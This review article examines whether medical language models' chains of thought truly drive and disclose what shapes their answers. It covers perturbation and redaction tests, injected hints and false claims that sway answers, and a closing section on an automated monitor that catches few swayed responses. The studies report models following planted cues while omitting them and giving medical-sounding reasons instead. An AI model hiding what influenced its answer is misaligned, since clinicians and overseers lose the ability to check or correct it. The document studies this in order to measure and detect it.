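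In the study, a single rater graded DeepSeek's answers at each stage, not its chain of thought. The cases are public, so DeepSeek may have trained on them. The two scores also aren't fully comparable, because a list offers more chances to lose marks than a single diagnosis. But *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* found a similar pattern across 21 models and 29 cases, where the models were most consistently weak at differential diagnosis and choosing tests.

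MedR-Bench suggests that the steps get worse when information is missing. In one version, the models had a single round in which to request tests. R1 requested 44% of the tests in the case reports, and its diagnostic accuracy fell from 89.8% to 71.8%. The share of false steps rose from 5% to 13% in R1's responses and from 5% to 17% in o3-mini's. QwQ-32B was the exception, with slightly fewer false steps. For most of these models, the steps therefore need more checking when doctors have fewer test results to check them against.

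### Do similar patients get similar reasoning?

Experienced doctors are thought to use a familiar pattern of reasoning for each type of problem. If models did too, a hospital could check a model's reasoning on a few typical cases and expect it to hold for similar patients.

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for such patterns in 750 written explanations. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, had each diagnosed 50 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine under three prompts. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph whose points are findings and diagnoses and whose lines mean "supports" or "argues against". A formula then scored the similarity of any two graphs from 0 to 1.

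Graphs for clinically similar cases scored 0.475 on average, and graphs for dissimilar cases scored 0.472. Patel also compared pairs of models on the same case, and the average was 0.488 when both models were right and 0.484 when both were wrong. Patel concludes that accuracy and the structure of reasoning are different things, and warns that an audit of one case may not apply to similar ones.

These numbers, however, measure little of the medical content. In the comparisons between cases, about 89% of the score came from the general form of the graphs, such as the mix of kinds of lines, and only about 0.3% came from shared findings and diagnoses. When Patel shuffled the medical labels at random, the score was still 0.466. The scores for right and wrong pairs are only slightly higher, so they probably reflect form too.

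A separate analysis of the medical content found slightly more overlap between similar cases than between dissimilar ones, but both figures were close to zero. The method is too unreliable to rule out a real pattern. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each converted the same explanations into graphs, the content of the two sets overlapped by only 0.125. Patel presents the result as evidence against detectable patterns, not as proof that none exist. No doctors worked through the same cases, so it is unknown whether their explanations would have scored higher.

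### Raters can grade only the text they see

In *Punching Above Its Weight*, the pancreatic cancer study, R1 far outscored o1 on reasoning, although each gave fully accurate answers to 14 of the 20 questions. The higher score does not necessarily mean that R1 reasons better.

But the raters compared R1's own trace with a filtered version of o1's, which a second model writes because OpenAI hides the original. The paper lists this and DeepSeek's efforts to make R1's reasoning readable as possible reasons for o1's low marks. In MedR-Bench, R1's coverage differed by 12.5 points between its trace and its response for the same diagnoses, which gives an idea of how much the choice of text can matter. Zhou and colleagues' reasoning score for o3 has a similar weakness, because OpenAI hides that model's full trace too.

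In the pancreatic cancer study, two pancreatic surgeons graded the answers, but two other physicians, chosen for their expertise in generative AI, graded the reasoning without seeing the questions or the responses. They could judge whether the text flowed logically, but they had little chance of spotting an outdated drug recommendation.

R1 never scored below 4 out of 5 for logical coherence or error handling, even on the two questions where its answer scored 2 or less for accuracy. On the study's scale, a 4 for error handling means only a few minor errors. Yet on one of those two questions, R1 wrongly ruled out adagrasib, which US guidelines recommend as a later treatment for tumours with a particular mutation. The reasoning scores therefore measure plausibility more than medical correctness.

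### A correct and complete chain may not have caused the answer

Specialists could fix many of these problems by grading the full trace against steps written by experts, with extra weight on steps that affect safety. They still couldn't tell from the text whether the model used the steps in its trace to reach its answer.

For example, a model that chose lisinopril only because of the daughter's remark could still write the correct mechanism and every other step on the experts' list. Its chain would score 100% for both truth and coverage.

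False steps can be just as misleading about what caused the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study outside medicine, found that most errors in reasoning traces did not contribute to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned the line of thought that contained them.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a checklist can be used to verify what a model states but not why it states it. Of the six aspects of clinical reasoning they examined, existing instruments covered faithfulness least well. The researchers recommend measuring faithfulness separately, with experiments that alter the reasoning or the case.

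## Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

When researchers remove or damage one step of a medical chain of thought, the model usually gives the same answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the written reasoning doesn't drive the answer, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, most of the models were small, and one of the main tests altered the question instead of the chain. There is also evidence that the reasoning does influence the answer, since moving part of a reasoning trace to a clean copy of the question can push a model towards a wrong answer.

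### How perturbation tests work

In a perturbation test, researchers edit the question or the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In the angioedema case, they might delete "no hives or itching" from the question and have the model start again, or replace the bradykinin step in the chain with the histamine one and have the model continue from there.

If deleting "no hives or itching" from the case description changes the answer, the model relied on that clue, but it may have used the clue before it wrote anything. Only editing the chain tests whether the written text matters. Deleting a step tests whether the answer depends on it, and inserting a false step tests whether the text can change the answer. The results can differ because a model may be able to reach the same answer without the deleted step.

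These tests need controls. A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so researchers should rerun the unedited version. Any odd text can change a model's answer, so they should also try a harmless edit, such as adding an irrelevant sentence.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model can still see the question and may work out the answer again. Jia and Mu reduce this problem by making the model continue directly from the false step. If researchers instead show the model the whole altered chain and ask for the answer in a new message, the model can more easily start over.

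Outside medicine, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared the results of several of these tests with labels of whether each chain was faithful. On one question set, agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) ranged across four models from −0.03 to 0.41 for removing steps and from 0.11 to 0.54 for adding mistakes. Adding mistakes did better for every model, but neither test is reliable enough to tell whether a particular chain is faithful.

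### Removing the clues that a chain cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and then an answer, and each step had to quote a phrase from the question. For each step, the team replaced only that step's phrase in the question with "REDACTED" and had the model answer again from the beginning.

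They calculated four measures, averaging the first three over questions:

- Causal density is the share of redactions that change the answer.
- Damage is the share of redactions that turn a right answer wrong, among questions the model first got right.
- Rescue is the share of redactions that turn a wrong answer right, among questions the model first got wrong.
- Net flip is damage minus rescue.

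Suppose a model correctly answers "lisinopril" to the angioedema question in five steps, which quote in turn the man's age, the swelling, the two-hour onset, the absence of hives and the word "lisinopril". If only redacting "lisinopril" changes the answer, the question's causal density and damage are both 1/5, or 0.20. Suppose the model then gets a second question wrong, also in five steps. Two redactions change its answer to the right one, and a third changes it to a different wrong one. The causal density is 3/5, or 0.60, and the rescue is 2/5, or 0.40. Over both questions, causal density is 0.40 and net flip is 0.20 − 0.40, or −0.20.

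Afolabi and colleagues read a negative net flip as a likely sign of unfaithfulness, because removing a step that the model really needed should do more harm than good. Their results were:

| Model | First answers right | Causal density | Damage | Rescue | Net flip (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |
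| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 of 100 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) |

The published net flips differ slightly from damage minus rescue. Only about one in ten redactions changed an answer. The team concluded that the models' explanations were often plausible but weakly faithful.

### Problems with the redaction test

The net flip is the weakest part of the evidence. Rescue can be measured only on questions a model first got wrong, and there were just 8 of these for ChatGPT, 11 for Gemini and 14 for Claude. The interval for the net flip includes zero for Gemini and Claude.

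Net flip also compares shares of two very different groups. ChatGPT's damage of 0.05 applies to 92 questions, which is equivalent to losing about 4.6 right answers. Its rescue of 0.31 applies to 8 questions, which is equivalent to gaining about 2.5. The same calculation gives a loss of 8.0 and a gain of 2.4 for Gemini, and a loss of 9.5 and a gain of 2.0 for Claude. So the redactions did more harm than good for all three models, although the paper says that they improved predictions more often than they harmed them. The accuracy figures agree with this calculation. ChatGPT fell from 92% to 90%, Gemini from 89% to 84%, and Claude from 86% to 78%. (The paper's text gives Claude's drop as one point, but its table gives eight.)

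Some of the rescues may also be due to chance. Afolabi and colleagues do not report rerunning the unedited questions, and a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try. Claude scored 86% on these questions here and 89% with a different prompt in another part of the study, without any redaction.

The evidence for low causal density is stronger, but exam questions could produce this result even if the models reasoned faithfully. In the paper's example, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large bubbles containing microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. One edit redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still included his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The hair and the blood cells also remained, so a specialist who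 had used every clue would still make the same diagnosis.

The test can also err in the other direction. A model might recognise the syndrome from the silver hair before it writes anything, then mention the hair in its explanation. If redacting "silver hair" from the question changed the answer, the step would count as causal, even though writing it had no effect. Causal density therefore measures how much the answer depends on the quoted clues, and is weak evidence of whether it depends on the written reasoning. The published prompts show that the redactions were made in the question, although Jiang and colleagues describe the study as redacting reasoning steps. They call it the closest existing partial solution to measuring faithfulness in clinical reasoning.

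Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that the word "REDACTED" may itself disturb a model, and propose repeating the test with neutral placeholders. They also note that removing one clue at a time gives a lower bound, because it misses cases where several clues matter together. The reasoning steps they tested were part of the response, so the test did not cover any hidden reasoning trace.

### From acute to chronic mountain sickness

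Xu and colleagues edited both the questions and the chains of thought. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. Nine of the models were ordinary open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two were open reasoning models with 8 billion, and three were commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

The team asked Llama 3.1 8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, which travellers can get when they climb too high too fast. The model correctly chose acetazolamide over dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. The team then changed "acute" to "chronic" and asked again. Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which long-term residents of high places produce too many red blood cells. In its new chain of thought, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", reasoned about the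 acute disease and chose acetazolamide again.

The chain was wrong, but the answer was probably still the best of the four. *The efficacy and safety of acetazolamide in chronic mountain sickness* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) pooled five trials with 137 participants. Acetazolamide reduced the share of red cells in the blood by 2.7 percentage points, although the clinical symptom score did not clearly improve. The review *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia* describes acetazolamide as one of the most effective drug treatments for chronic mountain sickness. The trials tested treatment, while the edited question is about prevention, but none of the other options is obviously better.

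Xu and colleagues made similar edits throughout the benchmarks. They changed a patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". They checked whether the new chain mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. They could do this only for the 11 open models, because they had stored the commercial models' answers without the chains.

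| Model | Mentions the change, same answer | Mentions the change, new answer | No mention, same answer | No mention, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 open models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Meditron 7B | 13.5% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 52.5% |

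In 72.9% of cases, neither the chain of thought nor the answer reflected the edit, a share the team calls the Chain-Decoupling Rate. A program searched the chains for the new word, so it could have missed paraphrases. The team therefore also had a language model judge whether each chain used the new information, and the rate was almost the same, at 74.3%.

Half of this measure is whether a model keeps its answer after the question is edited, and it is hard to fault a model for that. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought the edit had clearly changed the right answer. Both were confident that the original answer still held for 60.4%, so keeping it was often correct. For many of the others, it was unclear what the model should have done. One clinician also considered 27% of the edited questions medically invalid.

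The chains rarely mentioned the edits. This result is more telling, but it also has an innocent explanation. A chain that explains how a drug works doesn't need to mention that the patient is now 75 instead of 45. More than half of the edits changed only age or sex, judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied. The 72.9% includes both chains that left out an irrelevant detail and chains that, like the one on mountain sickness, were about the wrong disease. Only the second kind is clearly a failure, and a clinician could catch it by comparing the chain with the question.

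Changed answers can also be harmful. The clinicians examined 75 answers that had changed after an edit. One judged 17% of them harmful and the other 33%, and they agreed that 13% were harmful.

### Damaging the chain itself

Xu and colleagues' second test more directly examines whether the text drives the answer. They damaged chains of thought by cutting them short, deleting a step, altering a number, swapping two steps or inserting an irrelevant sentence, and then had the model continue. The median change in average accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Mistral 7B and HuatuoGPT-o1 did slightly better with damaged chains.

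But accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. The study's figures for individual edits show that this happened. For five of the models, the share of answers that changed was:

| Model | Irrelevant sentence added to chain | One step deleted from chain | Chain cut short | Irrelevant sentence added to question | One sentence deleted from question |
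|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 22% | 30% | 34% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 14% | 26% | 26% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1% | 5% | 17% | 19% | 34% |
| Med42 8B | 5% | 12% | 23% | 26% | 42% |

Adding an irrelevant sentence can serve as a control. Deleting a step from the chain changed the answer at most 7 percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to it, so single steps mattered little. Cutting the chain short changed the answer 8 to 18 points more often than the same control, even though the model could rewrite the missing steps, which suggests that several steps together had some influence. Deleting a sentence from the question changed the answer 14 to 16 points more often than adding an irrelevant one.

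The edits to the chain were also mild, and none inserted a false medical claim. The altered number was chosen at random, shifted by at most seven, and could have been a patient's age or a step number. Some of the irrelevant sentences, such as a reminder about the order of operations, seem to have been written for mathematics.

Stronger edits to the reasoning have more effect on the same model. Gemma 2 9B lost only 0.7 points of accuracy in Xu and colleagues' test, but Jia and Mu's corrupted steps led it to a wrong answer nearly a fifth of the time on clinical knowledge questions. The effect also varied with the type of error. On MMLU as a whole, a confident statement that a wrong option was correct misled Gemma 31.0% of the time, while contradicting a factual premise did so only 8.5% of the time. The histamine error is of the second kind, so a model might often write it and still reach lisinopril.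 Early errors also had more effect than late ones (33.5% compared with 22.5% across all of Jia and Mu's tasks).

If one reasoning step doesn't affect the answer, the steps around it still might. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which mostly studied mathematics, found that a few influential steps were often scattered among many that hardly affected the answer.

### Answering without a chain

In a third test, Xu and colleagues compared the nine ordinary open models' accuracy with and without a chain of thought. The median model was 0.4 percentage points less accurate with one. The team takes this as further evidence that the chain is decorative. The result also agrees with other findings that asking for steps doesn't reliably help on medical questions.

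However, a chain can influence answers without improving them. When the models wrote a chain, Llama 3.1 8B did 12.1 points worse and Qwen2.5 7B did 10.7 points worse. At most 3% of answers were unreadable, so formatting errors can't explain most of the drop. Writing the chain evidently changed many of these models' answers, usually for the worse. This is a good reason not to ask a small model for steps, but it does little to support the claim that the steps have no effect.

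A larger medical model did benefit from reasoning. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested a 31-billion-parameter model on 217 pairs of similar cases in maternal and child health, counting a pair as correct only if both diagnoses were right. The model got 53.5% of pairs right when it answered directly, and 63.6% when it could reason for up to 3,000 tokens and the researchers then made it finish any incomplete answer.

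In 94 of the 434 individual cases, the model had not given a usable answer by the end of its first attempt. In 75 of these, the trace already stated a diagnosis. When made to finish, the model gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75. The model may have taken its answer from the trace, or both may have come from an earlier internal decision. Adewuyi and colleagues did not edit the traces, so they can't tell which happened.

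Telling a model to base its answer on its written reasoning doesn't seem to make it do so. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B to choose only an answer that followed from their written steps. A score for whether answers changed more after meaningful edits than after harmless ones stayed near 0.5, the level expected by chance.

### The distilled DeepSeek-R1

The distilled 8-billion-parameter R1 had a Chain-Decoupling Rate of 50.9%, well below the overall 72.9%. Most of the difference comes from answers that changed without any mention of the edit, which made up 35.8% of R1's cases and 16.6% overall. The lower rate therefore may not mean that reasoning models pay more attention to their chains. R1's chains mentioned the edit in 13.4% of cases, less often than those of Llama 3.1 8B (16.5%), an ordinary model of the same size and family.

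The distilled R1's chain mentioned the edit and its answer changed in 7.5% of cases, one of the highest shares, compared with 3.7% for Llama. But its answers changed more often in general, so this is weak evidence that the chain caused the changes. Meditron 7B had an even lower Chain-Decoupling Rate, 25.6%, because its answers were so unstable, which shows that a low rate doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

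Xu and colleagues also report that for 93% of questions, the distilled R1 kept its original answer after at least one of three cuts to its chain. They describe this as early commitment, but the model continued reasoning after each cut, and one cut left three quarters of the chain in place, so the model could often have rebuilt the missing part.

The distilled R1 that Jia and Mu tested rarely followed a corrupted step. But they altered the numbered steps in its response, after it had finished its reasoning trace, so their result is weak evidence on whether the trace drives the answer. Neither team tested the full R1 or any of the leading models of late 2026.

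### Chest X-rays

Models that interpret images can also give explanations that don't match what influenced their answers. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models on chest X-ray questions, altering the text or the image. They scored the explanations for clinical fidelity, causal attribution (crediting what influenced the answer) and whether their tone conveyed the right level of confidence.

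Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, although some of the open models were just as accurate. Scores on clinical fidelity were much closer, at 36.1% for proprietary models and 31.7% for open ones. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. In radiology, a hint in the referral note could therefore shape an explanation that is supposed to describe the scan.

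Four readers checked the automatic scoring. It agreed strongly with radiologists on attribution (Kendall's tau-b of 0.67), moderately on fidelity (0.39) and hardly at all on tone (0.09), so the attribution result is the most trustworthy of the three.

### Moving a trace to a clean question

The most direct medical evidence that reasoning text can affect an answer comes from *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026). They added a misleading sentence to medical questions, either giving false evidence for a wrong option or simply asserting that the option was correct. They then selected 40 traces in which a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of R1 had chosen that option without mentioning the added sentence.

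The researchers removed the misleading sentence from each question. They then cut each trace at every fourth sentence, attached the part before the cut to the question, and had the model complete the answer 30 times from each cut. With the misleading sentence gone, any shift towards the wrong option had to come from the trace.

The traces did shift the answers. The model typically reached a 50% chance of choosing the wrong option about a third of the way through the trace when the misleading sentence contained false evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it only asserted an answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad conclude that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while a bare assertion acts closer to the final answer.

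The 40 traces were not typical, because the researchers chose questions on which the misleading sentence clearly affected the model. They also had no matching traces from clean questions. A trace may come close to stating its answer near the end, so some of the late rise could happen with any trace. But this is less likely to explain an effect that appears a third of the way through.

These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because deleting one step leaves the rest of the argument in place, while a third of a trace can contain a whole line of reasoning. Researchers trying to find out why R1 skipped heparin for the man with leg pain would therefore probably learn more by replacing its entire discussion of treatment than by deleting one sentence. They could also look for the cause in the model's activations, but Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had done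 so.

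## Does the reasoning reveal what swayed the answer?

Suppose a referral letter contains a colleague's wrong guess at the diagnosis, and a model adopts it. A doctor reading the model's output would want to know that the guess influenced the answer. In tests on medical questions, open reasoning traces usually mention this kind of influence, but the responses often leave it out. The leading commercial providers withhold the full trace.

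Researchers test whether the reasoning reveals what swayed the answer by using an injected cue, a sentence added to a question to push the model towards a chosen option. In the angioedema case, they could ask the question once as written and once with the sentence "The patient's daughter is sure the amlodipine did this." If the model answers lisinopril the first time and amlodipine the second, the cue probably swayed it. Researchers then check for disclosure, a mention of the cue in the trace or the response.

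### The first hint tests

In an influential early test from 2023, summarised in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. On new questions the models often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

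Reasoning models revealed what swayed their answers more often than ordinary models did. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to general-knowledge questions. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base.

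Chua and Evans suggest that training explains part of the difference. Developers of ordinary models often use a learned grader that scores the whole output, which may give a tidy argument a higher score than an admission that the professor's view influenced the answer. Chua and Evans tested this by having GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same answer. Excluding ties, the response that did not disclose the cue scored higher in 63% to 71% of pairs. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the graders that developers use. But it is consistent with R1's training, in which most of the reward did not depend on the content of the trace.

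### Why DeepSeek-R1's rate ranges from near 0% to 95%

Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint and found that R1 disclosed them only 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. In 2026, Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found much higher disclosure rates for R1 with similar hints.

| Study | Cue | What counted as disclosure | R1's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
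| Anthropic | Six kinds of hint | A Claude model's judgement | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | Saying that the cue changed the answer | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Black square next to an option | The same | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | User asks "Are you sure?" | The same | Near 0% |
| Young | Five kinds of hint | Claude Sonnet 4 judges that the hint was a reason for the answer | 74.8% |
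| Young | The same | The text matches a list of phrases | 91.6% |
| Young | The same | A phrase match, or a majority of three model judges | 94.8% |

Young's three figures come from the same 1,193 answers, so the 20-point spread among them is due entirely to the scoring method. Young (2026) explains in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that the methods measure different things. A trace that includes "the daughter blames amlodipine" and then argues for amlodipine on medical grounds mentions the cue but doesn't show that the answer depended on it. For hints based on someone's opinion, the phrase list with the three judges counted 97.3% of swayed answers as disclosed across 12 models, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%.

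The scoring method can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B was first of the 12 by one method and seventh by another. The rest of the gap between 39% and 74.8% is harder to explain, because the two studies also used different prompts and different versions of R1.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on whether researchers read the reasoning trace or the final response. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched each separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a wrong hint. In 55.4% of cases only the trace contained such words, in 32.4% both did, and in 11.8% neither did. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 responses contained one, but 93% of its traces did. The word lists included common terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long trace may contain for other reasons, so the true disclosure rate for traces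 is probably lower.

### Wrong hints on medical exam questions

Afolabi and colleagues' redaction test showed that removing one clue seldom changes an answer. They also added a hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to each of their 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

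ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but that includes the 20 questions on which it did not follow the hint, where a model may well mention the hint to reject it. Of the 80 answers that did follow the hint, between 39% and 64% disclosed it.

Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other two models, so disclosing the hints did not make it any safer. The disclosure could still help a reader who notices it and becomes suspicious.

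The test may have undercounted mentions of the hint, because a program searched for set phrases and could have missed subtle ones. The team also read only the explanations in the responses, and the hint may have appeared more often in any hidden traces. A model may also reasonably treat a line labelled "Hint" as reliable information from the user. Afolabi and colleagues accept that following it is unsurprising, but argue that a medical model should appraise all the information it receives.

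The researchers also repeated the kind of test that had misled GPT-3.5. They showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then a question whose correct answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned the answer's position. Because the pattern hardly affected the models' answers, its absence from the explanations is not evidence that they left out a real influence. Newer models may be less susceptible to such patterns, or MedQA may be too easy for a pattern to matter.

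### Is there a trade-off between safety and accuracy?

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues ran a larger test, with 1,804 medical questions and seven models from 2024 and 2025. They used seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each hint came in two versions that favoured different options, so every question had 15 versions, including the original without a hint.

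The team measured how often a model did not switch to the hinted option and, when it did switch, how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The second measure is best read as a share of the switched answers, because a figure caption describes it as a conditional probability and the results make sense only that way. The printed formula instead divides by all hinted questions, which would give a model that never switched a score of zero. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, acknowledged the hint in up to 84% of the cases where it switched, and it also switched less often than average.

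GPT-4o resisted hints well but acknowledged only 20% to 30% of those it followed. Acknowledgement rates were lowest, averaging below 10%, for hints hidden in the prompt's structure and hints that cited the model's own earlier answer. The team left the seventh model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, out of this measure because it often gave no explicit reasoning.

Ji and colleagues combined the two measures into a safety score and plotted it against accuracy on the hint-free questions. More accurate models tended to have lower safety scores (correlation −0.53), and the researchers call this a universal trade-off. Seven models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.92 to +0.37, and the models' accuracies ranged only from 78.2% to 82.8%.

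The benchmark's name refers to a 45° line on the plot, where safety and accuracy are equal. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°, although it was the least accurate of the seven. A model that scored 50 out of 100 on both would lie exactly on the line, so being close to it doesn't make a model good. The three models nearest the line are all general reasoning models or distilled from one, which agrees with Chua and Evans's finding that such models disclose more. HuatuoGPT-o1, trained to reason about medicine, had a low safety score.

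### False evidence and bare assertions

Medical records are unlikely to contain explicit hints. A more realistic danger is a wrong diagnosis that doctors copy from one note to the next until it looks like established history. In September 2026, Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two kinds of influence on the same 8,627 medical questions.

Each question came in five versions. One had no cue. Another ended with a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option, such as "Segment VIII is functionally integrated with the left hepatic ductal drainage system." A third simply asserted that the same wrong option was correct, as in "The correct answer is D." The last two gave true evidence or a true assertion for the right option. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested the distilled 14-billion-parameter R1, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The models chose the targeted wrong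 option this often:

| Model | No cue | False evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

The assertion gave no reason, yet it swayed all three models more than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.3% with the false evidence and to 44.0% with the assertion.

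Little of this switching is due to chance. The researchers took 444 questions that the distilled R1 had first answered correctly and asked them again without any cue. The model switched to the targeted wrong option 5.2% of the time, compared with 69.4% after false evidence and 86.0% after the assertion.

The source of an assertion strongly affected GPT-5.4's answers. When the assertion came from an authority such as a guideline, the model chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than without a cue. The increase was 53 points when no source was named and only 4 when the patient made the assertion. The daughter's remark about amlodipine might therefore have little effect on GPT-5.4, while the same remark in a discharge note could be dangerous. In *MedOmni-45°*, however, guidelines disrupted the models least, so the effect of a source may depend on the wording or the model.

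### What the traces and responses disclosed

Linzmayer and Elhadad measured disclosure on 1,153 of the questions, all with cues that named no source. GPT-4.1 labelled each trace and response by whether it mentioned the cue. A person who labelled 100 samples without seeing GPT-4.1's labels agreed with it on 97.

The cue appeared in 81% to 98% of traces but in only 7% to 90% of responses, depending on the model and the cue. These ranges include answers that resisted the cue. A doctor is more concerned with the answers that followed it, and the study's other figures make it possible to estimate how many of those disclosed it:

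| Model | Trace, either cue | Response, false evidence | Response, bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 14B | 88% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hidden | 95% | 17% |

Models swayed by false evidence nearly always included the false claim in their responses, but models swayed by a bare assertion usually left the assertion out and gave medical reasons for the wrong option.

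Part of this contrast comes from the scoring rules. A response counted as disclosing false evidence if it repeated the claim, even as the model's own knowledge. It counted as disclosing the assertion only if it referred to the assertion itself, not if it merely reached the same answer. When a response presents a false claim as fact, the doctor isn't told where the claim came from, but she can still look it up, as she could the patient's weight in the apixaban case. With a bare assertion, she has nothing comparable to check.

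### How a silent trace carries the influence

Even the reasoning traces sometimes omitted the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad moved these traces, a few sentences at a time, to copies of the questions without the cue. They used only questions on which the cue had raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points.

An invented trace of 80 sentences shows how the method works:

1. The researchers give the model the clean question with none of the trace and sample 30 answers. Three of them (10%) choose the wrong option.
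2. They add the first four sentences of the trace to the clean question and have the model continue from there, again 30 times. Perhaps four answers are now wrong.
3. They repeat this with the first eight sentences, then the first 12, and so on to the end.
4. They plot the share of wrong answers against the length of the borrowed text. If the share jumps from 20% to 60% between sentences 24 and 28, something in those four sentences pushed the model towards the wrong option.

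In the real traces, false evidence took effect earlier than assertions did. The chance of the wrong answer, averaged over the whole trace, was therefore higher for false evidence, typically 56% compared with 24% for assertions.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, using 40 silent traces in which the model had resisted the cue. They added longer and longer portions of each trace to the question, which still contained the cue. The chance of the wrong answer fell as the portions grew, ending at 3% when the cue was false evidence but 28% when it was an assertion. Even a complete line of sound reasoning did not fully protect the model from the effect of being told the wrong answer.

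### Can a monitor catch a swayed answer?

Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1-mini as an automated monitor, although it is weaker than two of the three models it was checking. It saw the question without the cue, plus either the trace or the response, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had swayed the answer. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of answers to clean questions would trigger it. The monitor then caught these shares of the swayed answers:

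| Text the monitor read | General instructions | With guidance on warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trace | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, response | 9% | 23% |
| Distilled R1 14B, trace | 18% | 41% |
| Distilled R1 14B, response | 18% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11% | 19% |

With guidance, the monitor caught 78% of swayed answers by reading GPT-OSS-120B's traces, its best result, but at most 32% by reading any model's responses. The guidance described signs such as deferring to a source that is not in the case. The researchers wrote it after studying the same data they used for the test, so the monitor would probably catch less than 78% in new cases. Without guidance, those figures fell to 46% and 18%, and the distilled R1's traces were no better than its responses.

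On questions without a misleading sentence, the monitor's scores barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones, so it was not simply flagging wrong answers. But it had the advantage of a copy of the case without the misleading sentence, which it would not have in a hospital. If a patient's record contains a false diagnosis, the monitor's copy will usually contain it too, and the monitor may treat it as fact.

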